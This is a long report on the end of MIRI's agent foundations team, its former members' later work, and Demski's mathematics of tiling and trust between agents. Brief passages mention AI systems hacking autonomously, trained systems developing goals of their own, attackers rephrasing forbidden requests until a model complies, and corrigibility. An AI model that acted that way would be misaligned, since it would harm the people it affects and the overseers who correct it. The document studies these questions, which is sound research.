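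A commenter outside AI safety attacked the comparison in a long reply, arguing that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also be unusually easy to define precisely, so its success is little evidence that agency can be defined precisely too. Above all, researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either. People resemble the theorists' agents only in some ways. Showing where the resemblance fails might be the most important thing such a theory could do, and that requires studying real minds.

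Another reader answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes are. The reader said thought alone had produced Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. The critic responded that such ideas succeeded only after scientists tested them and discarded the mistaken ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both allow that thinking can produce a new concept. The examples do not show that thinking alone can establish where the concept applies.

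The critic's point about current models seems the strongest. Since Altair wrote in 2025, it has become harder to argue that theorists of agents can learn nothing from existing systems. By the time Ngo wrote his retrospective, he could point to a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked autonomously. Kosoy is closer to the critic than to Altair here, since she wants experiments that test theorists' ideas. An institution for agent foundations would therefore have to settle a disagreement among its supporters about what the work should involve.

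The team's influence may also have been wider than its critics think. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, calls the team "a slam dunk at the time" and says that many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is a real achievement, but it does not show that anyone has used the theory to make a system safer. How much the break-up affected the field also depends on what counts as agent foundations. One of Ngo's readers saw more promise in other theoretical research, including game theory for many agents and using causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo replied that he considered those two, at least, to be agent foundations. By his definition, much of the field never depended on MIRI's staff.

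If little was at stake, the end of the team should have had no visible effect on how anyone builds or tests AI, and few people besides its former members should have used their later theories. The clearest evidence against this view would be a case where someone applied one of these theories to a trained AI system and learned something that other methods had missed. A lack of such cases by 2026 would not refute Altair, who expects the theory to matter for much more powerful systems, but funders would still have to support the work largely on faith.

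### What the disagreement turns on

The loss of an institution matters most if its members shared a programme. The commenter who was helping the researchers in mid-2024 reported that they had not yet agreed on leadership or an agenda. That fits their record of theories with a single main author. It could also mean that Soares and Yudkowsky had led the group, which needed no leadership of its own until they withdrew. Sabien concludes from MIRI's history that projects have a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. He adds that smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than large or vague ones. If so, a researcher with a well-defined theory would have better prospects than a team without one.

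The participants also disagree about what would happen to the research questions. Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski to continue roughly as before, and he expected to. Others might have changed topics because a funder preferred it, because a result led them somewhere new, or because they were finally free to. Only changes made to suit a funder would support the fear that theorists without an institution lose control of their subject. Judging whether that happened requires evidence of why each researcher changed topics, as well as a list of the new topics.

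Funding is also disputed. According to Sabien, MIRI likes to try unusual things without having to justify each one exhaustively, and a colleague there once joked that wages are for people who can show the value of their work within an hour. A salary let researchers spend years on an idea that might fail. Grant applicants have to explain themselves more often, though Demski hoped to avoid some of this through small donors who already valued his research. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), whose long-term plans include a hub for several research organisations, complains in its appeal on the funding site Manifund that "every output-driven incentive" in the field punishes slow work that is hard to explain. AFFINE was asking for money when it wrote this, but the worry is reasonable. MIRI's salaries were not secure either, since they lasted only while its leaders had hope for the research.

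Researchers who no longer share an employer can still meet, but it is unclear how well meetings replace working together. Kosoy lists conferences as one part of a community that would also have organisations and training. In *ricraz's shortform*, a running series of notes, Ngo wonders whether people get real value from the many conferences available or mainly go to feel important. He is less worried about those on agent foundations. He has also given money directly to some of the people with whom he has his most productive research discussions. A conference can introduce two people whose theories overlap, but colleagues can return to the same unfinished proof every week. Joint work that continues after a conference would be better evidence of its value than high attendance.

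## Where the researchers went

Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, all former members of MIRI's agent foundations team, worked independently for about two years. In 2026 they joined Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. A fourth member of the team, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, left AI research and now works on raising human intelligence through genetics. None of the four seems to have taken a job at a university or an AI company.

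### Who was on the team

MIRI named only Garrabrant when it announced the end of the team. Demski confirmed his membership in August 2024, when he wrote about losing his job. For everyone else, the best evidence is MIRI's staff list, *Our Team*, which includes five researchers on the theory of agents: Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Benya Fallenstein.

The list is undated, but it names Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Lisa Thiergart as research manager, so someone was still editing it around the time the team left. Some entries are much older. Demski's entry describes him as still finishing a doctorate at the University of Southern California. Garrabrant's describes him as a specialist in assigning probabilities to logical statements and omits the theories he had published since 2020. MIRI calls the list "non-exhaustive", and in late 2024 a member of its communications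 staff conceded that a page, apparently this one, was out of date. The list is therefore evidence that someone worked at MIRI, but not that they were still there in June 2024.

Benson-Tilsen joined in June 2017, and a podcast host who interviewed him in 2025 said that he had spent seven years at MIRI. If so, he left at about the same time as the team. Eisenstat published a paper with Garrabrant in December 2024 and has since joined him and Demski in a group at Resolution that plans to continue the old team's research. Together with the staff list, this makes it very likely that Eisenstat belonged to the old team. Fallenstein joined MIRI's research team in 2014, and her ideas helped to start the engineering push of 2017, but there seems to be no public record of whether she was still on the staff in 2024 or what she has done since.

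The members came to MIRI from different backgrounds, and several had other careers open to them. Garrabrant has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he applied theoretical computer science to counting problems. Eisenstat studied pure mathematics at Waterloo and then worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically. Benson-Tilsen was on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley. Demski had worked on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete thinking system. With his Google experience, Eisenstat could probably have found a well-paid job at an AI company in 2024, so his decision to stay with the theory suggests that he still believed in it.

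### Demski's two years of independence

Demski has given the fullest account of losing his job. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he says the discussions leading to MIRI's decision took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, as did applying for grants and jobs afterwards. In August he still had no funding, but for the sake of his "sanity & happiness" he mostly stopped worrying about it and went back to work.

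Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters make regular payments to people whose work they like. Readers thought his highest level of support, $50, was too low, and one pointed out that he would need hundreds of people paying that much to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and somebody promptly signed up for it.

By 2025 he had funding through Manifund, and he continued his main research, on tiling and on when one intelligence can trust another. That spring he supervised four people at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a research project. He began holding office hours that anyone could ask to join. At Inkhaven, a writing residency, he wrote thirty posts of at least 500 words each in a month. He was now working more openly, as he had hoped to when he left MIRI.

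Demski also stayed in touch with Eisenstat after they stopped working for the same employer. He reviewed Eisenstat's theory of condensation, wrote another post developing ideas from the review, and thanked him for conversations about other work.

In 2024, Demski also said he was still interested in using current AI systems to speed up safety research. He later spent two months on what he called "vibe research", by analogy with "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes the code they want and an AI model writes it. Resolution, where he now works, is investing heavily in automated research of this kind.

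### Eisenstat and Garrabrant

Eisenstat and Garrabrant seem to have said much less in public about what they did after MIRI, so this account relies on their publications. In December 2024 they published a paper on factored space models with Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang and Holger Dell. The paper has six authors, more than any of the group's earlier papers, and four of them do not appear on MIRI's staff list. The six probably did much of the work while MIRI was still paying Eisenstat and Garrabrant, since the paper came out less than six months after the team ended and work by six people on a new mathematical theory usually takes longer than that. The collaboration should therefore not be credited to the two researchers' independence from MIRI.

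Eisenstat also developed condensation, a theory of how information can be sorted into concepts. One of the new team's projects at Resolution builds on it.

Garrabrant published little during these years. As of May 2025, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Scott Garrabrant*, listed only one work since 2021, the paper on factored space models. The bibliography does not cover online posts, where he had introduced geometric rationality in 2022. As of April 2025, his latest post on the forum LessWrong was a question about concave utility functions from April 2023.

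He stopped posting more than a year before he lost his job, so the job loss cannot have caused his silence. MIRI's secrecy might explain the silence before June 2024, and unfinished work might explain it both before and after. His record shows that counting publications can be a misleading way to measure the effect of the break-up. Looking only at the period after June 2024 would suggest that he lost momentum when he lost his employer, but his output has hardly changed since 2021.

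### The new team at Resolution

Researchers from two organisations launched Resolution, at first called Sequent, in mid-2026. Some came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Others came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

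In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the team's members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to work "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team" and to create new theory for understanding minds. Their current projects concern concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency* to readers who want to know the reasons for these topics. The team plans to hire more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

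Gillen agrees with much of MIRI's case for ending the old team. He thinks that agent foundations, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence above technical research. But he also sees value in continuing to "chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment". MIRI and the new team therefore differ less in their forecasts than in how they respond to them. Both choices can make sense, since being good at proving theorems about agents does not help much with persuading governments.

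One reason for joining was the chance to speed up the research with AI, although Gillen does not know how much this will help. Resolution wants to automate alignment research, and he worried that methods for doing that might make AI systems more capable in general and leave less time to make them safe. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing capabilities and avoid work that might extend them. He adds that the team's arrival is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and he expects disagreements about which research should come first.

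Resolution's structure might keep such disagreements contained. A few research directors have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas, and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Gillen does not say who directs the agent foundations team. The theorists intend to take on interns, which is an early sign of independence in hiring, because Resolution did not plan at its launch to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship.

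The arrangement shares a weakness with MIRI's, in that the group will again need the continued support of leaders who work on other things. Those leaders may want results sooner than theorists can promise them. They expect that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and hope some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied "more prosaically" to existing language models. Gillen wants curiosity, as well as the danger from AI, to guide the research, because he thinks people otherwise drift away from the confusions they most need to resolve.

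Resolution's policy on secrecy is much closer than MIRI's to what Demski wanted. Resolution will publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused.

The new employer also has far more money than MIRI had, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported MIRI in 2017 despite its reservations about the agenda. Nine years later, it is indirectly helping to pay three of the people who worked on that agenda.

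Resolution's founders believe that researchers make the fastest progress when they work in the same building and talk regularly. They argue that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, there will be very few rounds of exchange before superintelligence arrives. They were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, and their main example is their own experience of working together. Still, three theorists who had tried working independently accepted an offer to join a shared institution. Their choice is only moderate evidence that theorists need an organisation, because they may have wanted the salary or the AI tools as much as each other's company. Because they joined, their time as independent researchers has a clear beginning and end, so what they wrote then can be compared with what they wrote at MIRI.

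### Benson-Tilsen's move to human intelligence enhancement

Benson-Tilsen changed fields completely. He had worked with Garrabrant on logical induction before joining MIRI's staff, where he studied uncertainty about mathematics, reasoning about what would follow from false mathematical claims, and decision-making that an agent would still endorse after reflecting on it. On Manifund, he now describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes research on using reproductive technology to have more intelligent children.

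The project held several events between March and September 2025. Six speakers discussed genomics and reproduction at a small conference in April, and more than a hundred scientists, entrepreneurs, parents and enthusiasts came to the main event, the Reproductive Frontiers Summit, in June. The project had also published articles, including a statement of what it hopes reproductive genetics will make possible and a roadmap of the technologies involved. Its research was on chromosome selection, a proposed method in which doctors would choose individual chromosomes for an embryo, instead of choosing among embryos whose chromosomes combined by chance. Benson-Tilsen planned one or more white papers on the method.

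His goal is still to reduce the risk that AI will destroy humanity. In early 2025 he explained part of his reasoning to another Manifund user. He said smarter people might be able to solve alignment quickly, because it is a technical problem that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle work out. Greater intelligence might not speed up persuading the world to stop building AI as much, because that is a "big messy problem" involving huge numbers of people. He also gave substantial probability to a future in which nobody slows AI down but AI is hard to build. In that case, he thought, better algorithms would keep bringing the danger closer, and the sooner alignment was solved, the more harm that would prevent.

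He was not certain of this. He wrote that alignment might be so difficult that even much smarter people would need a long time, and that coordinating the world might be easier than it looks. He mostly agreed with the other user's long-term vision, and his doubts were about strategy.

The plan's weak point is timing. Nobody can yet perform the stronger forms of genetic enhancement, and a child born by such a method would need about twenty years to become a researcher. If the median forecast in MIRI's 2023 staff poll is right, the first enhanced children would be in primary school, at best, when artificial general intelligence arrived. The plan can therefore work only if AI is much harder to build than MIRI's staff expected, or if governments stop its development.

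Benson-Tilsen argues for stopping the development of artificial general intelligence. According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he wants society to stigmatise it as it does gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The interview also covered whether human enhancement could come fast enough. One chapter is titled "The State of AI Alignment Research: 0% Progress". The wording is the host's, but if it reflects Benson-Tilsen's opinion, he judged alignment research even more harshly than MIRI did.

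He probably did not change fields to please a funder. His project had raised only about $28,000 on Manifund before a single donation of $75,000 arrived near the end of 2025. By then he had been doing the work for most of a year. The project may have had other income, but grants for AI safety were easier to find than grants for this work.

His move also brought him closer to the views of MIRI's leaders. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to halt AI and then have smarter people solve alignment, and Benson-Tilsen now works towards both. Of the four researchers whose later careers are known, only he followed that view so far that he gave up the theory. The theory might still matter to his plan, since the smarter people he hopes for would have to start from earlier work.

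### Others who left earlier or worked beside the team

MIRI's staff had changed a good deal before 2024. "Logical Induction" has five authors. MIRI's staff list includes three of them, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen as researchers and Soares as president, but not Andrew Critch or Jessica Taylor.

Gillen says on his LessWrong profile that he worked at MIRI on "Vivek's team", which was separate from the agent foundations team, and later did alignment research that was "vaguely agent foundations". In comments collected there, he says he would be much more optimistic if there were a theory that predicted an upper limit on an agent's "regret" from assumptions about the environment, and that still worked when the agent learned or built a successor. In machine learning, regret is the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done. He would test the theory on simple AI agents in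 many toy environments, including some designed to break its assumptions, to see whether it correctly predicts when the agents will fail. He thinks most agent foundations research can be seen as working on some part of this problem. Alex Altair, by contrast, sees little use for experiments in his own work.

Altair now leads his own research group, Dovetail. Dovetail's *Contributors* describes him as an independent researcher and former MIRI fellow. The group's other four contributors in 2025 were a physicist with a doctorate, a master's student and two undergraduates, none of whom mentions having worked at MIRI.

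Evan Hubinger, who picked highlights from MIRI's research in 2020, went to Anthropic, where in 2025 he headed a team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he wrote with Garrabrant and three others in 2019, is about the danger that a trained system will develop goals of its own. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, co-founded Aligned AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on defending language models against attackers who try many versions of a forbidden request until one succeeds. Both moved towards work on existing AI systems, unlike most members of the 2024 team.

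| Person | Connection with MIRI | Latest known position | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | On the team in June 2024 | Resolution, 2026 | Large nonprofit, after independent work |
| Scott Garrabrant | On the team in June 2024 | Resolution, 2026 | Large nonprofit, after independent work |
| Sam Eisenstat | Very probably on the team | Resolution, 2026 | Large nonprofit, after independent work |
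| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Very probably on the team | Berkeley Genomics Project | Small organisation in another field |
| Benya Fallenstein | Research staff from 2014; membership in 2024 uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jeremy Gillen | Another MIRI research team | Resolution, 2026 | Large nonprofit |
| Alex Altair | Former fellow | Dovetail, 2025 | Small research group |
| Evan Hubinger | Researcher in 2020 | Anthropic, 2025 | AI company |
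| Stuart Armstrong | Research associate | Aligned AI | Small company |

### How a survey of the field classified them

Before the reunion at Resolution, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put the former colleagues' work under different headings. It lists Demski and Eisenstat under agent foundations, and the paper on factored space models under "natural abstractions", the study of whether different minds will form the same concepts because the world itself favours them.

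This doesn't show that the group had split, with Garrabrant moving into another field. Eisenstat is an author of the same paper, so his work falls under both headings, and someone can contribute to a neighbouring subject without leaving the old one. Garrabrant had also been asking which concepts are natural since at least 2021, when MIRI employed him and he used the example of colour and "bleen".

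The survey's method also limits how much the headings can show. Arb Research went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and organised about 800 links, but its staff spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They tried to include early work that is hard to explain, but admit that they mostly failed and captured work that was ready to be written up. A researcher like Garrabrant, who publishes one paper in several years, will appear under whichever heading fits that paper. The survey covers technical work on AI systems, so it excludes Benson-Tilsen's project, which aims to change the people who will build them.

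## Did the direction change? Demski's work on trust

Abram Demski has written more about his research since leaving MIRI than anyone else on the old team, so his work is the clearest test of whether the break-up changed what the researchers studied. When he left, he named tiling as his main programme. In tiling, properties survive self-modification in the way a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. A reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* asked whether this meant something like accurate copying. Demski replied that an AI might keep the properties that make it safe and change everything else about itself. He said the difficulty was trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose behaviour one cannot predict in detail, rather than copying.

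### Löb's theorem and agents that rely on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, within some mathematical theory T, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it could build a successor with the same goal and the same rule, but with a faster computer. It would have to reason as follows:

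1. Building the successor is allowed only if the agent can prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
2. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find proofs that the agent has not found. It knows only that the successor acts on proofs in T.
3. So if the successor takes some action b, then T proves "b achieves the goal".
4. To conclude that b really does achieve the goal, the agent needs to prove in T that "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".

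Löb's theorem, which lets the two programs in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, blocks the last step. If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So unless T already proves that b achieves the goal, the agent can't establish that a proof of this would be reliable. It can trust the successor about actions it could have justified itself, but not about the others, which are the reason for building a successor. Adding the general principle that whatever T proves is true, and letting the enlarged theory apply the principle to itself, would not repair T. The enlarged theory would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" and therefore, by Löb's theorem, that 0 = 1.

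The theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" looks harmless. One proof uses Gödel's result that no consistent theory of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". If we add "P is false" to T, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. This means T contradicts "P is false", so T proves P.

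An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. If T1 consists of T0 and the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, an agent using T1 can trust a successor using T0. But each successor needs a weaker theory than the last, so an agent that starts with T5 runs out of theories after five generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial ways around this. Demski's later work on tiling does not cite the solution that Soares announced in 2018.

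### Replacing proof with probability

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show this in *Understanding Trust*. They wrote the paper for ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment that began in 2024. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport were two of the four people Demski supervised at AI Safety Camp.

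Their definition of trust involves two agents, each considered at a single moment. The first trusts the second if it would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. If both are the same agent at different times, trust means that the agent would not prefer to rewrite itself. If a person is judging an AI, the question is whether people have good reason to leave the AI as it is, which is a version of the alignment problem. If an AI is judging a person, the question concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

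The agent in *Understanding Trust* has a policy, a table that gives an action for each observation it might make. Its memories count as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot might take a soldering iron to its own circuits, or it might only pretend to. The agent tiles if it never expects to do better by modifying itself than by pretending to.

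Many agents fail this test. Demski and colleagues show why with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and takes this as settled will refuse, since paying now loses $10 and gains nothing. Before the flip, the same agent can compare keeping its policy with handing control to a successor that would pay.

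| Choice before the flip | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating agent keeps its policy and refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updating agent hands over to a successor that pays | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| Updateless agent keeps its policy and pays | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |

The updating agent should accept the successor even if it has to pay a fee of $44. It would therefore choose to replace its own way of making decisions, which means that way of making decisions does not tile. The two most popular decision theories both have this defect, but updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does not. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin landed. It already pays, so it would gain nothing by switching to the successor.

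Dai's original version has a different weakness. It chooses one entry of the table at a time and treats the others as uncertain. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that it is now on the second try, and presses again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks it has only a 20 percent chance of pressing green on the other try, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It therefore presses red twice and gets $5. If it could, it would want to press green on the first try and modify itself to press green on the second, because that would guarantee $10. In 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose the whole table at once.

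### What the theorems assume

Dai's corrected theory tiles, and the proof is only a few lines long. It assumes that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the modification.

Demski and his co-authors are not satisfied with this result, because a single calculation fixes every action in advance and leaves no later agent to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for something harder, which they called the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee, based on what it knows about how the successor decides. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Demski compares this to trusting a modern chess program to win without knowing which moves it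 will make.

The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* therefore returns to Dai's original version, which decides each case as it arises. It makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and does not set off further modifications.
- **Fairness.** Rewiring oneself to respond in a certain way is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then responding that way anyway.
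- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will do whatever its decision rule selects, though it may not know what that is.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response its rule selects for the other observation is also part of the best combination of responses.
- **Faith in its own choices.** The agent expects a response that it knows only as "the one belonging to the best combination" to be worth at least as much as if it knew which response that was.

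Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth as much as its harmless twin paired with the response the modification would have forced. That pair cannot be worth more than the best available pair of action and response. Faith means that the agent expects to do as well as the best pair if it leaves the later response to a calculation of that pair. Coordination means that the agent's own rule would select the same response as the calculation, and the agent knows it will follow its rule. The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

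This is an advance on the short proof, because the agent trusts its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. But the coordination assumption still excludes the agent with the two buttons, because red is its best second press when judged alone, while the best pair is green and green. An earlier theorem in the same paper excludes such cases more crudely, using an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". Unlike the earlier theorem, the main one makes the agent reason about its own decisions, but neither shows how an agent would come to be free of such traps.

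The conclusion is also narrower than the word "trust" suggests. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent, and the theorem leaves open what it will do in that case. The theorem also holds whatever the agent's goals are, so an agent with terrible goals would have just as little reason to change. A designer would have to get the goals right by some other method before tiling was any help.

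### Weakening the assumptions

Demski and his co-authors call their results "mathematical sketches" and acknowledge their weaknesses. They regard the limits on self-modification as severe, and expect that further work can relax them a good deal but not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradox without a more careful framework for handling the two levels.

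The assumption of faith troubles Demski and his co-authors most. It requires the agent to know the value of a future choice, or to overestimate it, without knowing the choice. In chess, this would be like knowing exactly how good one's next move will be before thinking of it. They call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", which the theorem was meant to respect.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken that assumption. Suppose the agent's estimate of its future choice may be too low by up to $1. The proof uses the assumption of faith only once, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most the same $1. This part is easy to check. The follow-up then argues that the error shrinks to zero on average as a learning agent gains experience. That argument needs further conditions that are hard to assess, such as that the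 agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another. The follow-up shows that somebody found the original paper precise enough to build on, but it is undated and names no author, so readers can't tell from it whether anybody outside Demski's circle has taken up the theorem.

*Communication & Trust*, Demski's 2025 paper for ILIAD, addresses a different weakness of *Understanding Trust*. The earlier paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended, but a real robot might damage its computer through an ordinary action such as crossing a road. *Communication & Trust* drops the separate class, and the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

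A made-up example shows how trust works in a world like this. An agent expects to earn $100 later if its computation continues undisturbed, and $40 if something corrupts it. A shortcut saves $5 now but has a 10 percent chance of causing the corruption. Taking the shortcut is worth $5 + 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $99, which is less than $100, so the agent avoids it. If the agent expected the corrupted computation to earn $120, the shortcut would be worth $107, and the agent would take it. Whether the agent protects its own reasoning depends on how well it expects that reasoning to perform, so it needs no special rule about self-modification.

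### The unsolved problem of limited computing power

Both papers leave open the problem that Demski cared about most. Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts on the beliefs it started with. Those beliefs may be sensible if the agent is uncertain only about a coin, but an agent that is also uncertain about mathematics has to start before it has done much thinking. Under logical induction, early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that followed them would be bound by essentially arbitrary commitments.

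*Understanding Trust* uses a variation on Omega's coin to explain what a solution should do. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent sees several practice flips before the real one. Suppose that after seeing them, it puts the probability of heads at 95 percent. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would do after those particular flips, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have done after other practice flips, the agent should ignore what it saw and treat the coin as fair, because all the possible biases average out. An updateless agent thus learns from evidence when doing so is to its advantage. Demski wants an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm.

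It is not clear what would replace the practice flips, because an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything new. Eisenstat proposed an unpublished method that treats tomorrow's list of beliefs as the observation and uses a version of logical induction to assign probabilities to what that list will contain. Demski and his co-authors found a gap in this method: the agent can be certain that its beliefs will not change, so any change would be an event it had thought impossible. They conjecture that further consistency rules would close such gaps and make a tiling theorem possible.

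In his late 2024 Manifund appeal, Demski said he believed he was close to combining updateless decision theory with logical induction. He had a limited tiling result from Eisenstat and his own work with Martín Soto to build on. *Understanding Trust*, dated March 2025, is more cautious. It describes the theory he developed with Soto as "not a very good one" and notes that no tiling theorem came from it. Demski had warned in the appeal that slow progress was the biggest risk, and that research this abstract often takes decades to find an application.

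### From an agent's self-trust to trust in AI

By 2026 Demski had put this problem aside. Two undated versions of his mentor page for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced supervisors, show the change. In one, *Abram Demski*, he begins with an agent trusting itself, as the simpler case, and prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory. In the other, he writes that he has "de-prioritized these questions of perfecting decision theory" and wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI companies, and he asks for familiarity with logical induction instead. The second version is probably the later one, since it describes a project he was working on in 2026.

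Demski models the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. Both inductors update on what they learn, so the difficulties of updateless agents no longer arise. Demski and a collaborator, Anson Berns, adapted a standard of trust from *Deference Done Better*, a paper by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues. By that standard, a person defers to an expert if they would rather make every decision using the expert's opinions than their own. An AI that gave excellent advice about chemistry but misleading advice about its own safety would fail, because people should not leave some decisions to it.

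Berns has concentrated on proposals that fail the standard and Demski on proposals that meet it. They obtained many candidate results with the help of AI, and in 2026 Demski was still checking whether the mathematics was a good model of anything real. He acknowledges large gaps. The inductors ignore the possibility of self-fulfilling predictions, and their decision theory is naive in the ways he had spent years trying to correct. The project also deals only with whether an AI is aiming at the right target, not with whether training would produce such an AI.

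Demski is therefore still asking the same question, but with different mathematics. When he left MIRI, he already gave human trust in AI as one of two reasons to study tiling, and logical induction was already part of his plans. He has given up, at least for now, the hope of first finding a decision theory that an ideal agent would never want to replace. That requirement had ruled out many proposals; in *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for participants at AI Safety Camp, he wrote that tiling "weeds out a lot of bad answers that might otherwise seem good". A theory of trust that tolerates flawed decision-making could allow an AI that the stricter requirement would rule out.

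### What leaving MIRI changed

Demski links only some of these changes to MIRI, mainly his greater openness, a reaction to its secrecy. The weekly meetings of his AI Safety Camp project continued after the project ended, and anyone interested could ask to join. In 2026 he released the notes, recordings and AI conversations from his work with Berns before he had finished checking the results, so that others could take part. Publishing videos was harder for him because he dislikes listening to himself. He recorded most of the 2025 meetings but had put only two online by January 2026.

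The contrast with his years at MIRI is smaller than it first appears. According to his Manifund appeal, by late 2024 he had written 217 posts on the forum LessWrong and 19 academic-style papers, 12 of them peer-reviewed. He had also supervised newcomers through MIRI's summer programme and three other organisations, so neither conference papers nor mentees were new to him. Opening up his work in progress was the larger change, as one would expect from his complaint about secrecy.

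The papers since 2024 also contain older research. Demski told potential donors that there were many unpublished results and ideas on tiling, and that his main aim for 2025 was to publish some of them. The approach behind the main theorem of *Understanding Trust* came from Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen, who had worked on the problem as interns at MIRI. Independence seems to have helped Demski publish a backlog, but it is harder to say whether he also had new ideas faster.

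In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody still working on tiling apart from students he planned to supervise, and he mentioned the end of MIRI's programme when he explained why. But Yudkowsky and Soares had turned to other things before the team ended, and he thought people were also discouraged by the belief that superintelligence was only a few years away. He replaced some of the lost colleagues with people he had trained, and Hsia and Rapoport became his co-authors within a year.

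Demski's interest in current AI systems would probably have grown anyway, since he already had it when he left MIRI. In his Manifund appeal, he gave a 75 percent chance that he would spend at least 60 percent of his time on tiling over the following year, and the same chance that he would spend at least 30 percent applying what he had learned to language models. In January 2026 he published ideas for machine learning experiments that he said he would study if he were not doing agent foundations. He soon found someone who wanted to try some of them.

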